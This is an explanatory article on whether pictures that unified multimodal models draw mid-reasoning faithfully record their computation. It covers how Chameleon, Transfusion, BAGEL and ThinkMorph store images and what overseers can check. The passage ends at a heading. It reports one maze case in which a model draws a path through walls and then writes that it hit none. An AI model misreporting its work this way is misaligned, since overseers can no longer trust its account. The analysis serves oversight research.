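# Discrete image tokens and diffusion decoders in unified multimodal models: how far the displayed picture records the model's reasoning

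## Pictures as reasoning steps: the background

A unified multimodal model is a single neural network that both reads and generates text and images. It can produce a picture while it is still working on an answer. Given a puzzle, for example, it may write a few sentences, draw something, write a few more, and then give its solution. Researchers call this alternation between text and images interleaved reasoning. An intermediate picture is an image that the model generates before its final answer.

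Intermediate pictures seem useful for overseeing such a model, because a person can take in a drawing at a glance and a drawing of a plan seems to show the plan. Whether it does depends on what information the network kept after drawing and how it used that information, neither of which the person can see.

### A maze, a path and a list of moves

In *ThinkMorph*, Gu, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained a model of the same name to solve small grid mazes in three stages. The model receives an image with a start cell, a goal cell and some cells to avoid, and it must return a list of moves (up, down, left or right). It first writes a rough description of the map, then generates a copy of the maze with a route drawn over it in red lines and arrows, and finally writes out the moves and checks them.

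Drawing seems to help. ThinkMorph's base model solved 0.83% of the mazes in the navigation benchmark, a version trained to reason in text alone solved 49.17%, and ThinkMorph solved 86.67%. Because these models were trained separately, the comparison shows that training with pictures improves maze solving, but it doesn't show what any one picture contributed to an answer.

Suppose the model draws a red line through a maze from start to goal and then writes "right, right, down, down", which matches the line. The network could have found those moves in at least three ways. It may have worked out the route while writing the opening text, so that the drawing only illustrates it. It may have worked out the route while drawing and then read the moves off the line. Or it may have computed the moves afresh from the original maze, which is still available to it, and the moves match the line only because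 both are correct. The third possibility is hard to dismiss when the maze is easy. *Uni-MMMU* (2025), a benchmark for unified models, uses 6-by-6 mazes with exactly one solution, so any two processes that solve such a maze will agree, whether or not one used the other's output.

Generating more pictures does not settle how far they record the model's reasoning, because the same question applies to each one. In the maze task of *UniG2U-Bench* (2026), for example, the model must generate one image per move, each with a blue dot one cell further along, before it lists the moves.

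### What a transformer keeps

Like most language models, the unified models discussed in these sections are transformers. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. It generates by next-token prediction: from all the tokens so far it computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one, appends it and repeats. In the notation of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models*, the probability of a whole sequence is a product,

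$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_{i-1}),$$

and the part to the right of the bar, everything the model has read or written up to that point, is its context.

Earlier tokens influence the next one through attention. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes three vectors that each layer computes for every token. The query encodes what information is relevant to the token, the key encodes what information the token can provide, and the value carries the content it contributes. For a new token, the layer compares the query with the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values using those weights. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the system computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache, which *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calls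 "write-once per token and read-forever".

*Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) treats the cache as the model's memory state, with each prediction depending only on the cache and the incoming token. Once a drawing is finished, it can therefore influence the moves only through the stored image state. If a detail on the screen has no counterpart there, later text cannot use it.

The keys and values that deeper layers compute for a picture's positions can also carry information that isn't visible in the picture, because those positions have already attended to the earlier text.

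### How a picture gets into the sequence

Most of these models compress images first, because an image has too many pixels to handle one by one. They use an image autoencoder, which is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns the image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder turns the latent back into pixels. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the autoencoder in BAGEL, an open model from ByteDance. It shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight and keeps 16 numbers per position, so a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels goes from 786,432 numbers to 65,536. The decoded image resembles the original but is not identical, and details such as a thin maze wall can be distorted.

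A latent is still made of continuous numbers, whereas text tokens come from a fixed list. A codebook closes that difference. It is a learned list of vectors $e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_J$, and for each position with latent vector $z$ the system finds the nearest entry,

$$k = \arg\min_{j} \lVert z - e_j \rVert,$$

and keeps only the integer $k$. That integer is a discrete image token. A picture is now a string of integers, and a transformer can predict them one after another just as it predicts words; the model Chameleon draws this way.

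Turning image patches into integers rounds them, so two patches that differ slightly can become the same integer. For example, one patch might show a red line that just touches a wall and the other a line that just clears it. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists the loss of low-level detail as one of two main problems of fully discrete models.

Denoising is another way to make a picture. The model starts from random noise and refines it over many steps; *Diffusion Models* (2025) sums up the idea as "noise in, data out". The version that matters most in what follows is flow matching, and *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) gives its formula. During training, one takes a clean image or latent $x_0$ and pure noise $x_1$, and blends them:

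$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The network learns to predict the velocity $v$ along this path, which for a single pair is $x_1 - x_0$. To draw a picture, the sampler starts with noise at $t=1$ and moves back to $t=0$ in small steps, predicting $v$ again at each one. At any step, one can estimate the finished picture by computing $\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v$. This estimate is usually blurry early on, but it lets someone inspect a picture before the model has finished it. *Sketch, Don't Paint* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that ThinkMorph takes 49 steps for each picture. A denoising model of this kind revises the whole picture at every step, whereas a model that writes image tokens one at a time fixes each patch before it starts the next.

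### Making the picture and keeping it

Whether a model generates a picture as discrete tokens or by diffusion is a separate question from whether later text can attend to that picture. Transfusion and BAGEL generate pictures by diffusion and keep the denoised result in the context, where later text can attend to it. They are exceptions to the common assumption that discrete tokens return to the context and diffused images do not.

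The terms "discrete" and "diffusion" also overlap. *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) notes that Show-o uses discrete diffusion, a kind of diffusion that works on tokens. *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders* (2025) describes systems that predict discrete tokens and then use a diffusion model to produce the final pixels. Among models that use diffusion, *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) separates those in which one transformer processes text and image together from those that pass their internal features to a separate diffusion model. An overseer therefore cannot tell from the word "diffusion" alone what the model kept.

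### Four questions instead of one

Gu and colleagues define interleaved reasoning as a sequence of elements, each of them text or image, in which the model generates every element conditional on the problem and on all the elements before it. "Conditional on" is a weak guarantee. It means that the earlier material was available, and available material can go unused. So "is the picture a record of the computation?" needs breaking up. There are four things an observer might mean by it:

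1. Does the displayed picture match the stored image state? The observer sees pixels, while the model continues from tokens, latents, or features that it obtained by encoding the pixels again. If the line on the screen turns right at the third cell, does the stored state also have it turning there?
2. Does the picture follow from the reasoning before it? If the text said "down two, then right", does the line go down two and then right?
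3. Does the answer depend on the picture? Suppose someone removes the line or replaces it with another, and holds everything before it fixed. Do the moves change? Such a change to one step is an intervention.
4. Does the picture show how it was arrived at? Can one tell from the finished line whether the network tried another corridor first, or whether the whole route appeared at once?

Existing definitions of faithfulness cover part of this. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) requires that the text and images in a chain be causally relevant to the answer (question 3), and that each contain enough information on its own to derive the correct answer. In a maze, a correct red line meets the second requirement even if the model never reads the line. The definition was also made for models that use a tool to zoom into a given photograph. A crop comes from the input, so there is little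 reason to ask how the model arrived at it.

The four questions can have different answers for the same picture. *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a maze example in which the model writes out a planned series of moves, then generates an image showing a path that departs from the plan and cuts through walls. The model then writes that the path reaches the end "without hitting any walls". Even if the displayed pixels perfectly copied what the model kept, the picture would not record the plan.

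Li and colleagues split the failure into two losses. Here $\hat{w}$ is the maze state that the text specifies, $w^V$ is the state that the image shows, and $\tilde{w}$ is the state that the model reads off the image in its next piece of text. The first loss, $d(\hat{w}, w^V)$, measures how far the image departs from the instruction, and the second, $d(w^V, \tilde{w})$, measures how far the model's later reading departs from the image. Either can be zero while the other is large. The first loss corresponds to question 2. The second is close to question 3 but not identical, because a model could describe the line accurately and still copy its moves from the earlier plan, which only an intervention would reveal.

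A picture can also match the text perfectly without affecting the answer. Lu and colleagues found that on 41% of the items in one set of jigsaw puzzles, ThinkMorph stated its answer in text before drawing. On mazes, however, leaving out the picture while holding the opening text fixed cut the same model's accuracy from 72.2% to 24.2%. This is strong evidence that the model depends on the picture there, but question 2 is hard to apply. Gu and colleagues built the opening text to give only a coarse overview, so the picture may be the first place where a definite route appears. In that case, there is no earlier route for the drawn line to agree or disagree with.

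Showing that the model's moves depend entirely on its stored state does not answer question 1 either. The stored state could be vague about one corner of the maze while a separate decoder draws a crisp line there. The picture would then look more certain than the stored state is.

A correct picture in the context is not, by itself, evidence that the model's answer came from it. In *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026) gave models correct visual aids, which were puzzle images with a grid and coordinates added. The aids were useful, since proprietary vision-language models gained substantially from them, but most open-source unified models still scored near zero when they had to produce a complete solution. These models may have read the aids and failed later, so the result doesn't prove that they ignored them.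 Checking the final answer doesn't settle whether a model used the picture either. As *Journey Before Destination* (2025) points out, a model can reach a right answer through unfaithful steps and a wrong one through faithful steps. In the maze, for example, a model can list correct moves beneath a picture in which the line crosses a wall.

Question 4 stays open even when the other three have favorable answers. Lu and colleagues regenerated ThinkMorph's maze pictures from the same starting noise in separate 8-step runs. The moves matched those from the full 49-step run on 65.8% of the mazes. Two full runs from different noise agreed on 61.2%, so shortening the run changed the plan no more than changing the noise did. Runs of one or two steps produced a noisy copy of the map with no legible path. The route apparently takes shape early, and the later steps mostly refine texture. The finished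 maze shows none of this, because a line that was there almost from the start looks the same as one that replaced a discarded route.

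## When the picture is written as discrete tokens

Chameleon, which Meta described in 2024, is the simplest design because it generates a picture the same way it writes a sentence. One transformer uses one vocabulary for both, and every token it emits goes straight back into its context. Of all the architectures, this one should therefore be the most likely to make the picture a record of the computation.

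### Chameleon and Anole, step by step

*MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from Meta, gives Chameleon's figures. An image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a 32-by-32 grid of 1,024 tokens, each covering a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The codebook's 8,192 entries are part of the model's full vocabulary of 65,536, so the transformer handles image codes the same way it handles text tokens.

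When a user supplies a picture, such as the empty maze, the tokenizer rounds each square of the grid to its nearest codebook entry and passes only that entry's number to the transformer. The transformer looks up the number in its own table of token embeddings and works from the vector it finds.

Drawing doesn't involve this rounding at all. Once the model has begun an image, the transformer computes a hidden vector $h_i$ at each position from everything that came before. Its last layer, the output head, compares $h_i$ with one learned vector $w_j$ for each token $j$ in the vocabulary:

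$$p(k_i = j \mid x, k_1, \ldots, k_{i-1}) = \frac{\exp(w_j \cdot h_i)}{\sum_m \exp(w_m \cdot h_i)},$$

where $x$ is the prompt and the text so far. The software samples one token at a time from this distribution, row by row, until the grid is full. Then comes an end-of-image marker, and the text resumes. Later words attend to the keys and values at the image positions and at the marker.

A decoder on a side branch turns the codebook vectors $e_{k_1}, e_{k_2}, \ldots$ into pixels for the viewer. Deleting the decoder would not change the model's answer.

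The public release of Chameleon cannot generate images. Chern, Su and colleagues (2024), in *ANOLE*, restored this ability in a model they called Anole, using 5,859 training images and about half an hour on eight GPUs. They froze nearly the whole network and tuned only the part of the output head that scores image codes, which has fewer than 40 million parameters (4,096 weights for each of 8,192 codes would be 33.6 million). The layers that compute keys and values are therefore identical in Chameleon and Anole, so findings about how one model processes a picture should largely apply to the other.

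Anole became a common base for experiments with interleaved reasoning. *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025) uses it partly because 1,024 tokens per image keep a long chain practical. The paper also says that many open models advertised as unified can output text or images but not a mixture.

### Emu3.5 and the models of 2026

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence scaled up the same approach. *Emu3.5* (2025) describes a model with 34.1 billion parameters and a codebook of 131,072 entries, sixteen times as many as Chameleon's. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes about 4,000 tokens, so roughly eight would fill the model's context of 32,768 tokens. Much of the training data consists of video frames interleaved with transcripts, so text that follows a picture is common in its training.

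Writing 4,000 tokens one after another is slow, so the Emu3.5 team added a second way of drawing, Discrete Diffusion Adaptation, which starts with a full grid of noisy tokens and refines them together. This makes generating each image about 20 times faster. The attention rule matters for an overseer because it prevents later text from accessing the half-drawn versions. Noisy image tokens attend to the finished tokens before them and to each other, while finished tokens attend only to earlier finished tokens.

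Several 2026 models also write images as discrete tokens. *ARM* (2026) presents a 7-billion-parameter model that predicts image tokens one at a time, with a tokenizer trained to preserve both visual detail and the kind of meaning that language expresses. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) stores several codes per image position and fills the grid in parallel by masked diffusion. *Understanding Unified VLMs* (2026) explains that masked diffusion training replaces each token with a placeholder with probability $\beta(t)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $t$ does. Generation starts from a grid of placeholders and replaces them with image tokens over several rounds. An and colleagues also list LongCat-Next and LLaDA2.0-Uni, both from April 2026, as discrete models.

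### The replay argument

For a model that draws as Chameleon does, there is a neat argument that the token list is a complete log. In a transformer whose positions attend only backwards, the activations $a$ at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ depend on the weights $\theta$ and the tokens up to that position, and on nothing else:

$$a_i^{(\ell)} = f^{(\ell)}(\theta, x_1, \ldots, x_i).$$

Sampling is the only random step, and its results are the tokens themselves. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the emitted tokens can therefore run the transformer over the sequence and recompute every hidden vector, key, value and attention weight, as well as the probabilities of the tokens the sampler did not choose. The model could use only this information in producing later words.

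The log is also small. Chameleon's codebook has 8,192 ($2^{13}$) entries, so each token takes 13 bits and a picture takes 1,664 bytes, compared with 786,432 bytes for the raw pixels. An Emu3.5 picture with four times the area takes under 9 kilobytes. A laboratory could store every intermediate picture its model draws. Replay would also work for continuous vectors if they were saved exactly, but integers are easier to save that way.

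Different hardware rounds differently, so the recomputed numbers will match the originals closely but not perfectly. If the serving system compresses or discards part of the key-value cache, the replay has to do the same. With Emu3.5's faster method, which draws tokens in parallel, the finished tokens are enough to recompute what later text could attend to, but recovering the drawing process also requires either the intermediate grids or the random seed. In masked-diffusion models whose positions all attend to each other, activations change from round to round, so the log must include the order in which the tokens appeared.

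I expect a careful operator to handle these engineering details. The bigger problem is that, by the same argument, the prompt would count as a complete log of the reasoning. If the sampler always takes the most probable token, the weights and the prompt are enough to regenerate the entire run. With random sampling, the seed is needed too. A log that is "complete" in this sense makes the run reproducible, but an overseer wants something that a person can read, and looking at an unsolved maze doesn't show a person how the model solved it.

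Someone who saved only the displayed image cannot reliably recover its tokens, because encoding the pixels again can yield different ones. The decoder draws the image using codebook vectors, while the transformer uses a separate table of token embeddings. *Imagine while Reasoning in Space* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two tables in Chameleon and two other models. On average, only one of a code's ten nearest neighbours in one table was also among its ten nearest in the other. Among the fifty nearest, about 20% were shared. Two codes can therefore decode to nearly the same patch but have distant embeddings, or have close embeddings but decode to visibly different patches. The comparison covers only the input tables, so deeper layers may still bring look-alike codes closer together.

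A reader also can't interpret a single image token, such as code 5,013, the way they can read the word "right" in a list of moves. The code alone doesn't even determine its patch of pixels, because the decoder combines neighbouring positions. A person has to decode the tokens to see anything, which produces the picture again.

The tokens also don't display all of the model's computation. Chameleon fills the grid from the top row down, so if the start cell is at the bottom of the maze, it must draw the end of the route before the beginning. To get this right, it has to work out something about the lower rows while it is still emitting codes for the upper ones, and that work happens in the activations. Replay recovers the activations, but someone still has to interpret them.

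### A marker that draws nothing

The clearest measured example of such hidden content is at the end-of-image marker, a token that is the same integer after every picture and contributes no pixels. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) found that in Chameleon and Emu3 (the predecessor of Emu3.5), much of the information about an image that reaches the text passes through this position.

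They first measured attention. In layers 2 to 6 of the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon, the marker received 40% to 50% of the attention from text to the image part of the prompt. Attention alone would have been misleading, because the last image token received 66% to 86% of that attention in the middle and final layers, yet its activations carried almost no information about what the image showed.

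The stronger evidence comes from interventions. Serra and colleagues blocked text from attending to the marker, and in a separate run blocked it from attending to all the image tokens while leaving the marker available. Higher scores are better:

| Model and condition | Visual questions (VQAv2) | Captions (MS-COCO) | Captions (Flickr30k) | Naming animals (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, intact | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
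| Marker blocked | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Image tokens blocked | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Emu3, intact | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Marker blocked | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Image tokens blocked | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Chameleon names animals just as well when its text cannot attend to any image tokens. The result is weaker for Emu3, whose performance drops more on visual questions than on captioning when the image tokens are blocked, so "narrow gate" describes its captioning better than its question answering. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Emu3 themselves because the released versions specialised in either generating images or interpreting them.

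In another experiment, the researchers copied the marker's activations from a photograph of one animal into the run for a photograph of a different animal. The model's preferred answer switched to the copied animal in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. The same swap had no measurable effect in LLaVA, which reads images but writes only text.

All of these tests used input images, mostly photographs, and none used a picture that the model had drawn. By the replay argument, a transformer computes the same activations for a given sequence of tokens whether it emitted or received them, so the study didn't miss a special state that occurs only when the model draws the picture itself. But the context differs. Serra and colleagues usually put the image before the question, so the marker could only summarise the image. In interleaved reasoning, the marker comes after the problem and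 the opening text, and its activations can carry parts of a plan that the picture doesn't show. The image tokens also mattered more for detailed visual questions, and following a line through a maze is closer to answering one of those than to naming an animal.

Anyone who edits a drawn picture to see whether the answer changes must recompute everything after the changed token, including the marker. If the old marker stays in the cache, the model may still use a summary of the old picture when it writes the text, which would make the edit look as if it had no effect.

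Fine-tuning can change the gate, so it is not a fixed property of discrete tokens. When Serra and colleagues fine-tuned the models with the marker hidden from the text, the models regained most of the performance they had lost without it, because the information travelled by other routes. Later fine-tuning for interleaved reasoning could also shift the gate.

### Drawing the state after each move

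Li, Wu and colleagues built one of the first systems to reason with such pictures, Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought (MVoT), by fine-tuning Anole. After each piece of text, the model draws a picture, and both stay in the context for the next step.

The three tasks use small grids. In Maze, the model receives a maze and a sequence of moves, and must pick which of four labelled locations the moves lead to. In MiniBehavior, an agent has to pick up a printer and place it on a table, and the model predicts whether a given series of actions succeeds. In FrozenLake, the model predicts what happens when a character follows given moves across ice with holes in it, and the images are much more detailed. The moves are given in all three tasks, so the pictures track a changing state rather than record a search for a route, which the ThinkMorph drawings might do.

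Fine-tuning on pictures ran into a problem with the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which rewards probability on the correct token and treats all wrong tokens alike. A code that draws a nearly identical patch costs as much as one that draws a second agent in the wrong cell. The token discrepancy loss adds a penalty for visual distance. If $t_i$ is the correct code at position $i$ and $N$ the size of the codebook, then

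$$\mathcal{L}_D = \sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{MSE}(e_{t_i}, e_j)\, P_i(j),$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between two codebook vectors and $P_i(j)$ is the probability that the model gives to code $j$. Each term is the average visual error one would get by sampling from the model's prediction. Training minimises the sum of $\mathcal{L}_D$ and the ordinary cross-entropy.

The accuracies of the fine-tuned Anole variants, in per cent, were:

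| Variant | Maze | MiniBehavior | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 71.7 | 72.5 | 77.9 |
| Reasons in text with coordinates | 97.9 | 98.1 | 61.5 |
| Trains on interleaved pictures, writes only text | 86.8 | 84.1 | 64.6 |
| MVoT | 93.0 | 95.1 | 85.6 |
| MVoT without the token discrepancy loss | 74.7 | 72.3 | 72.6 |

Text reasoning performs best on the two simple tasks, where a few coordinates describe the whole situation, but does poorly on FrozenLake. Its accuracy there falls from 94% to 39% as the grid grows from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6, while MVoT stays above 83%. Li, Wu and colleagues trace 90.8% of text reasoning's errors on FrozenLake to wrong coordinates for the holes.

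The last row helps show whether the answer depends on the pictures. Without the extra loss, only 64% of the Maze drawings showed the intended change correctly, down from 93%, and stray patterns became far more common. Accuracy on both Maze and MiniBehavior then fell below that of the variant that draws nothing. This is consistent with the model following its own pictures even when they are wrong, but it doesn't prove it. The variants were trained separately and may differ in other ways, and on FrozenLake the variant without the extra loss scored higher than the one that draws nothing.

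Li, Wu and colleagues also passed MVoT's pictures to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose from 47% with text reasoning to 80% with the pictures on FrozenLake, and from 74% to 86% on Maze. The displayed pictures evidently contain information that another system can use. This doesn't show whether Anole used the same information, because GPT-4o worked from the pixels and Anole from the tokens.

### Janus-Pro writes tokens and reads something else

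The models described so far read images as the same integers they write. Janus-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also draws with discrete tokens, but drawing and reading have separate paths into one transformer (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Janus-Pro*). For drawing, a tokenizer with 16,384 codes represents an image of 384 by 384 pixels as 576 tokens, one for each 16-by-16-pixel patch. For reading, SigLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, supplies continuous features instead of codes. Each path has its own adaptor, a small network that converts its input into vectors for the transformer, and drawing has its own output head.

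Developers split the encoders to improve performance. Chen and colleagues argue that reading and drawing need different representations, and that a shared encoder makes the model worse at reading. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images, they list scores of 41.0 for the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro and 22.4 for Chameleon at the same size. The models differ in much besides their encoders, so the split can't explain the whole gap, but the gap shows why a developer might choose this design.

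Suppose Janus-Pro draws a route through a maze and a user then asks it to list the moves. While it draws, each new code depends on the earlier ones, as in Chameleon. But its training data consists of questions about images, plain text and pictures made from captions, so it has had little chance to learn to answer questions from its own codes. It learned to answer questions about images from the features that SigLIP produces, and SigLIP needs pixels. To list the moves this way, the decoder has to draw the maze, SigLIP encodes the drawing, and the transformer continues from the new features.

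Replay still works in that case if it includes the decoder and SigLIP. But the token list is no longer the stored image state, so changing one code can affect the answer only if the change shows up in the pixels and then in SigLIP's features. In one respect, this makes the model more like a human observer, since both now start from the displayed picture.

Discrete models can also keep a single path while using codes that carry more semantic information than Chameleon's. *ReasonUni* (2026) builds on X-Omni, which uses the same semantic codebook for input and output images and a separate decoder to render the pixels.

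## When the picture is denoised inside the same transformer

Chameleon's image codes stay in its context because the model treats them like any other token. A model that draws by denoising revises the whole picture dozens of times, so what stays in its context depends on how the software handles those versions.

### How Transfusion draws

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Transfusion*, trained a single transformer that generates text one token at a time and images by denoising. Each image enters the sequence as latent patches, ordered row by row and not rounded to a codebook, with one marker before them and another after.

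Suppose such a model has an unsolved maze and a rough description of it in its context. It then draws as follows:

1. The model samples the opening marker, just as it would sample a word, and this switches the software from text mode to diffusion mode.
2. The software appends patches of pure noise, $x_T$, to the sequence. The desired image size determines how many.
3. The transformer processes these patches, which can attend to the maze, to the text and to each other, and predicts how much of each one is noise.
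4. The software removes some of the predicted noise. The result, $x_{T-1}$, overwrites $x_T$ in the sequence, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until the picture is finished.
5. The software appends the closing marker and returns to text mode. The moves that the model writes next can attend to the finished latent.

Because of the overwriting, the transformer has only the current version of the picture. If the red line ran down the left corridor at first and down the right corridor at the end, the text that follows can attend only to the final version. The finished latent stays in the context, so the model can use its drawing without decoding it to pixels. The decoder is on a side branch, as in Chameleon.

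The activations from denoising are also lost. The transformer's input in the last denoising pass still contained a little noise, so the keys and values from that pass represent a slightly noisy picture. To let text attend to the finished latent, the software has to run the transformer over it once more and store the resulting keys and values.

Training combines two losses. For the images, Zhou and colleagues blend a clean latent $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$,

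$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so that larger $t$ means more noise. The model learns to predict $\epsilon$ itself, whereas a flow-matching model predicts a velocity. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right].$$

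The first term is the usual next-token loss on text tokens $y_i$. The second is the squared error of the noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta$, given the context $c$. The coefficient $\lambda$ balances the two.

The design makes interleaved reasoning possible, but neither term rewards the model for using a picture that it drew itself. The largest Transfusion model learned from plain text and from 692 million images with their captions, so little in its training would teach it to draw a maze and then read moves off the drawing. In training, text that follows an image also attends to the noised version, whereas during generation it attends to a clean one.

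Zhou and colleagues could also shrink an image to 16 patches by adding a small network that packs and unpacks them, so a picture would occupy 16 positions in the context, compared with 1,024 in Chameleon. Editing the stored state directly would be awkward, because each position covers about a sixteenth of the maze.

### The comparison that drew developers to denoising

Much of the design's early appeal came from a controlled comparison with Chameleon's method. Zhou and colleagues trained both kinds of model at sizes from 0.16 to 7 billion parameters, using the same data and amount of computation. The two autoencoders also had the same training data and architecture, except that Chameleon's included the rounding step and its codebook.

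With equal computation, Transfusion's images had about half the Fréchet inception distance (FID) of Chameleon's. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. Transfusion matched Chameleon at captioning with 21.8% of the training computation. It also matched Chameleon at predicting plain text with 50% to 60% of the computation, which Zhou and colleagues call surprising.

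Transfusion and Chameleon differ in more than the codebook, so the missing codebook may not explain all of Transfusion's advantage. Transfusion's patches attend to each other in both directions, and its images got worse when Zhou and colleagues removed this. The Chameleon models also included changes to the transformer that kept training stable. And lost image detail can't directly explain the gap on plain text. These results are from 2024, and some developers still used codebooks in 2026. A good FID score means only that the pictures look realistic, so a model could score well even if it never uses the route it draws through a maze.

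### BAGEL's three kinds of image token

BAGEL keeps Transfusion's basic idea but gives text and drawing separate weights, an architecture called the Mixture-of-Transformers. In *OmniTaskonomy*, Ge, Qin and colleagues (2026) call this architecture "well-adopted" and use BAGEL as the baseline for their experiments.

BAGEL has two full sets of transformer weights, with 14 billion parameters in total and 7 billion active for any one token. Tokens are assigned to a set by type alone, with one set handling text and the output of a vision encoder and the other handling image latents. Both sets share attention at every layer, so a word's query, computed with one set of weights, can match a latent's key, computed with the other.

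Deng and colleagues chose this design because the main alternative, a language model that steers an external diffusion model, compresses the whole context into a few tokens before image generation starts. They also tested how much to separate the weights. Among models with 1.5 billion parameters, the one with two full sets reached lower losses than a single shared transformer or one with only its feed-forward layers duplicated, and its advantage was largest for image generation.

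A picture can appear in BAGEL's sequence in three forms:

| Tokens | Where they come from | Role | Stored in the key-value cache? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noised latent tokens | The latent mixed with noise | Learning to draw, and drawing | No |
| Clean latent tokens | The latent without noise | Letting later text and images use the picture's fine detail | Yes |
| Vision-encoder tokens | Features that SigLIP2, a successor of Janus-Pro's SigLIP, extracts from pixels | Letting later text and images use what the picture shows | Yes |

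Each latent token covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels and contains 64 numbers, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes 4,096 tokens. The vision encoder accepts pictures of up to 980 by 980 pixels and divides them into squares of 14 by 14, which adds up to 4,900 tokens. One large picture can therefore fill about 9,000 positions.

The clean tokens remove Transfusion's mismatch for text, because text after an image attends to a clean copy in training as well. (Images that follow other images are a partial exception. Deng and colleagues train these on noisy representations of the earlier ones.)

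According to Deng and colleagues, BAGEL replaces the noised tokens in the context with clean ones when it finishes an image. This leaves open where the clean tokens come from. The software could keep the latent that the sampler just produced, or it could make a pixel round trip, decoding that latent to pixels and encoding them again. The vision-encoder tokens need pixels either way, since SigLIP2 cannot take latents as input.

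### What the released code does

In the released code, the picture makes the round trip. This is based on an inference script and the matching model code (both ByteDance, 2025), read from copies on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The copies carry ByteDance's copyright notice, but other developers have adapted them for their own demos, so an overseer should check the same functions in whatever version they run.

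The drawing function starts from random noise and moves through 50 time points in 49 updates, the same number of updates that Lu and colleagues give for ThinkMorph. At each update, the transformer attends to the cache but does not write to it, so the cache never contains noised tokens that would need to be replaced.

After the last update, the script decodes the latent, clips the result to the valid colour range and converts it to 8-bit pixels. It returns this picture and discards the latent.

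Two functions in the ByteDance model code can write an image into the cache, and both start from pixels. One runs the autoencoder's encoder and stores clean latent tokens, marked as having zero noise. The other runs the vision encoder and stores its features. No function in the released code writes a generated latent straight into the cache, though adding one would be easy, since it would only have to skip the encoding step.

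The latent that comes back from this trip is not quite the one that left. Converting to 8 bits loses some precision, and the autoencoder does not reproduce images exactly. The encoder also adds randomness of its own. For each number in the latent it computes a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and then returns

$$z = \mu + \sigma\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a fresh random draw. Encoding the same picture file twice therefore gives two slightly different latents.

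The ByteDance script never feeds a drawn picture back to the model. If the user wants a picture, the model can first write a plan, which the script adds to the context before it generates one image and stops. If the user wants text, the model writes text and draws nothing. To get moves after a drawing, a developer has to add a loop that passes the picture back as input.

When the requested output is text, BAGEL's script reads input images through the vision encoder alone and leaves out the latent tokens. The model code's evaluation function does the same. If a user passes a drawn maze back to this script and asks for the moves, the answer is based on SigLIP2 features, much as with Janus-Pro. The clean latent tokens, though prominent in the published design, are used only if the next output is another picture or the developer's own loop includes them.

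The developer also decides which text to include in the new input. If that input contains only the picture and the question, the model can no longer copy the moves from its opening text, but it can still solve the maze again from the walls in the picture.

### Fine-tuned versions of BAGEL

Gu and colleagues made ThinkMorph by fine-tuning BAGEL, using its official implementation, on about 24,000 reasoning traces from four tasks. Besides mazes and jigsaws, the model learned to draw a box around an object it has to find and to highlight the relevant part of a chart.

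Unlike BAGEL's script, ThinkMorph has to continue writing after it draws, so its software must put the picture back into the context. ThinkMorph builds on BAGEL's code, whose functions for this start from pixels, so it most likely rereads its own mazes from decoded pictures, though its developers could easily have changed that code. Maze accuracy fell sharply when Lu and colleagues left the picture out, so something from the picture gets back to the text, but this result can't show which path it took. An overseer needs to find the line in ThinkMorph's inference script that returns the picture, and see whether it adds latent tokens, vision-encoder tokens or both.

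A practical reason to keep the round trip of decoding and re-encoding is that it gives the model the kind of input it was trained on. In training, the clean tokens come from encoding existing picture files. A latent straight from the sampler can differ from anything the encoder would produce, and the model was not trained to read such latents.

A fine-tune can also drop pictures from the context. *Loom* describes a version of BAGEL that generates sequences of images and text, such as illustrated tutorials. It generates each new image from the overall text and a small sample of the earlier images instead of the full history. A viewer may see ten pictures while the model draws the eleventh from only a few of them. An overseer of such a system needs to know which pictures the software kept at each step and in what form.

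### What the round trip guarantees

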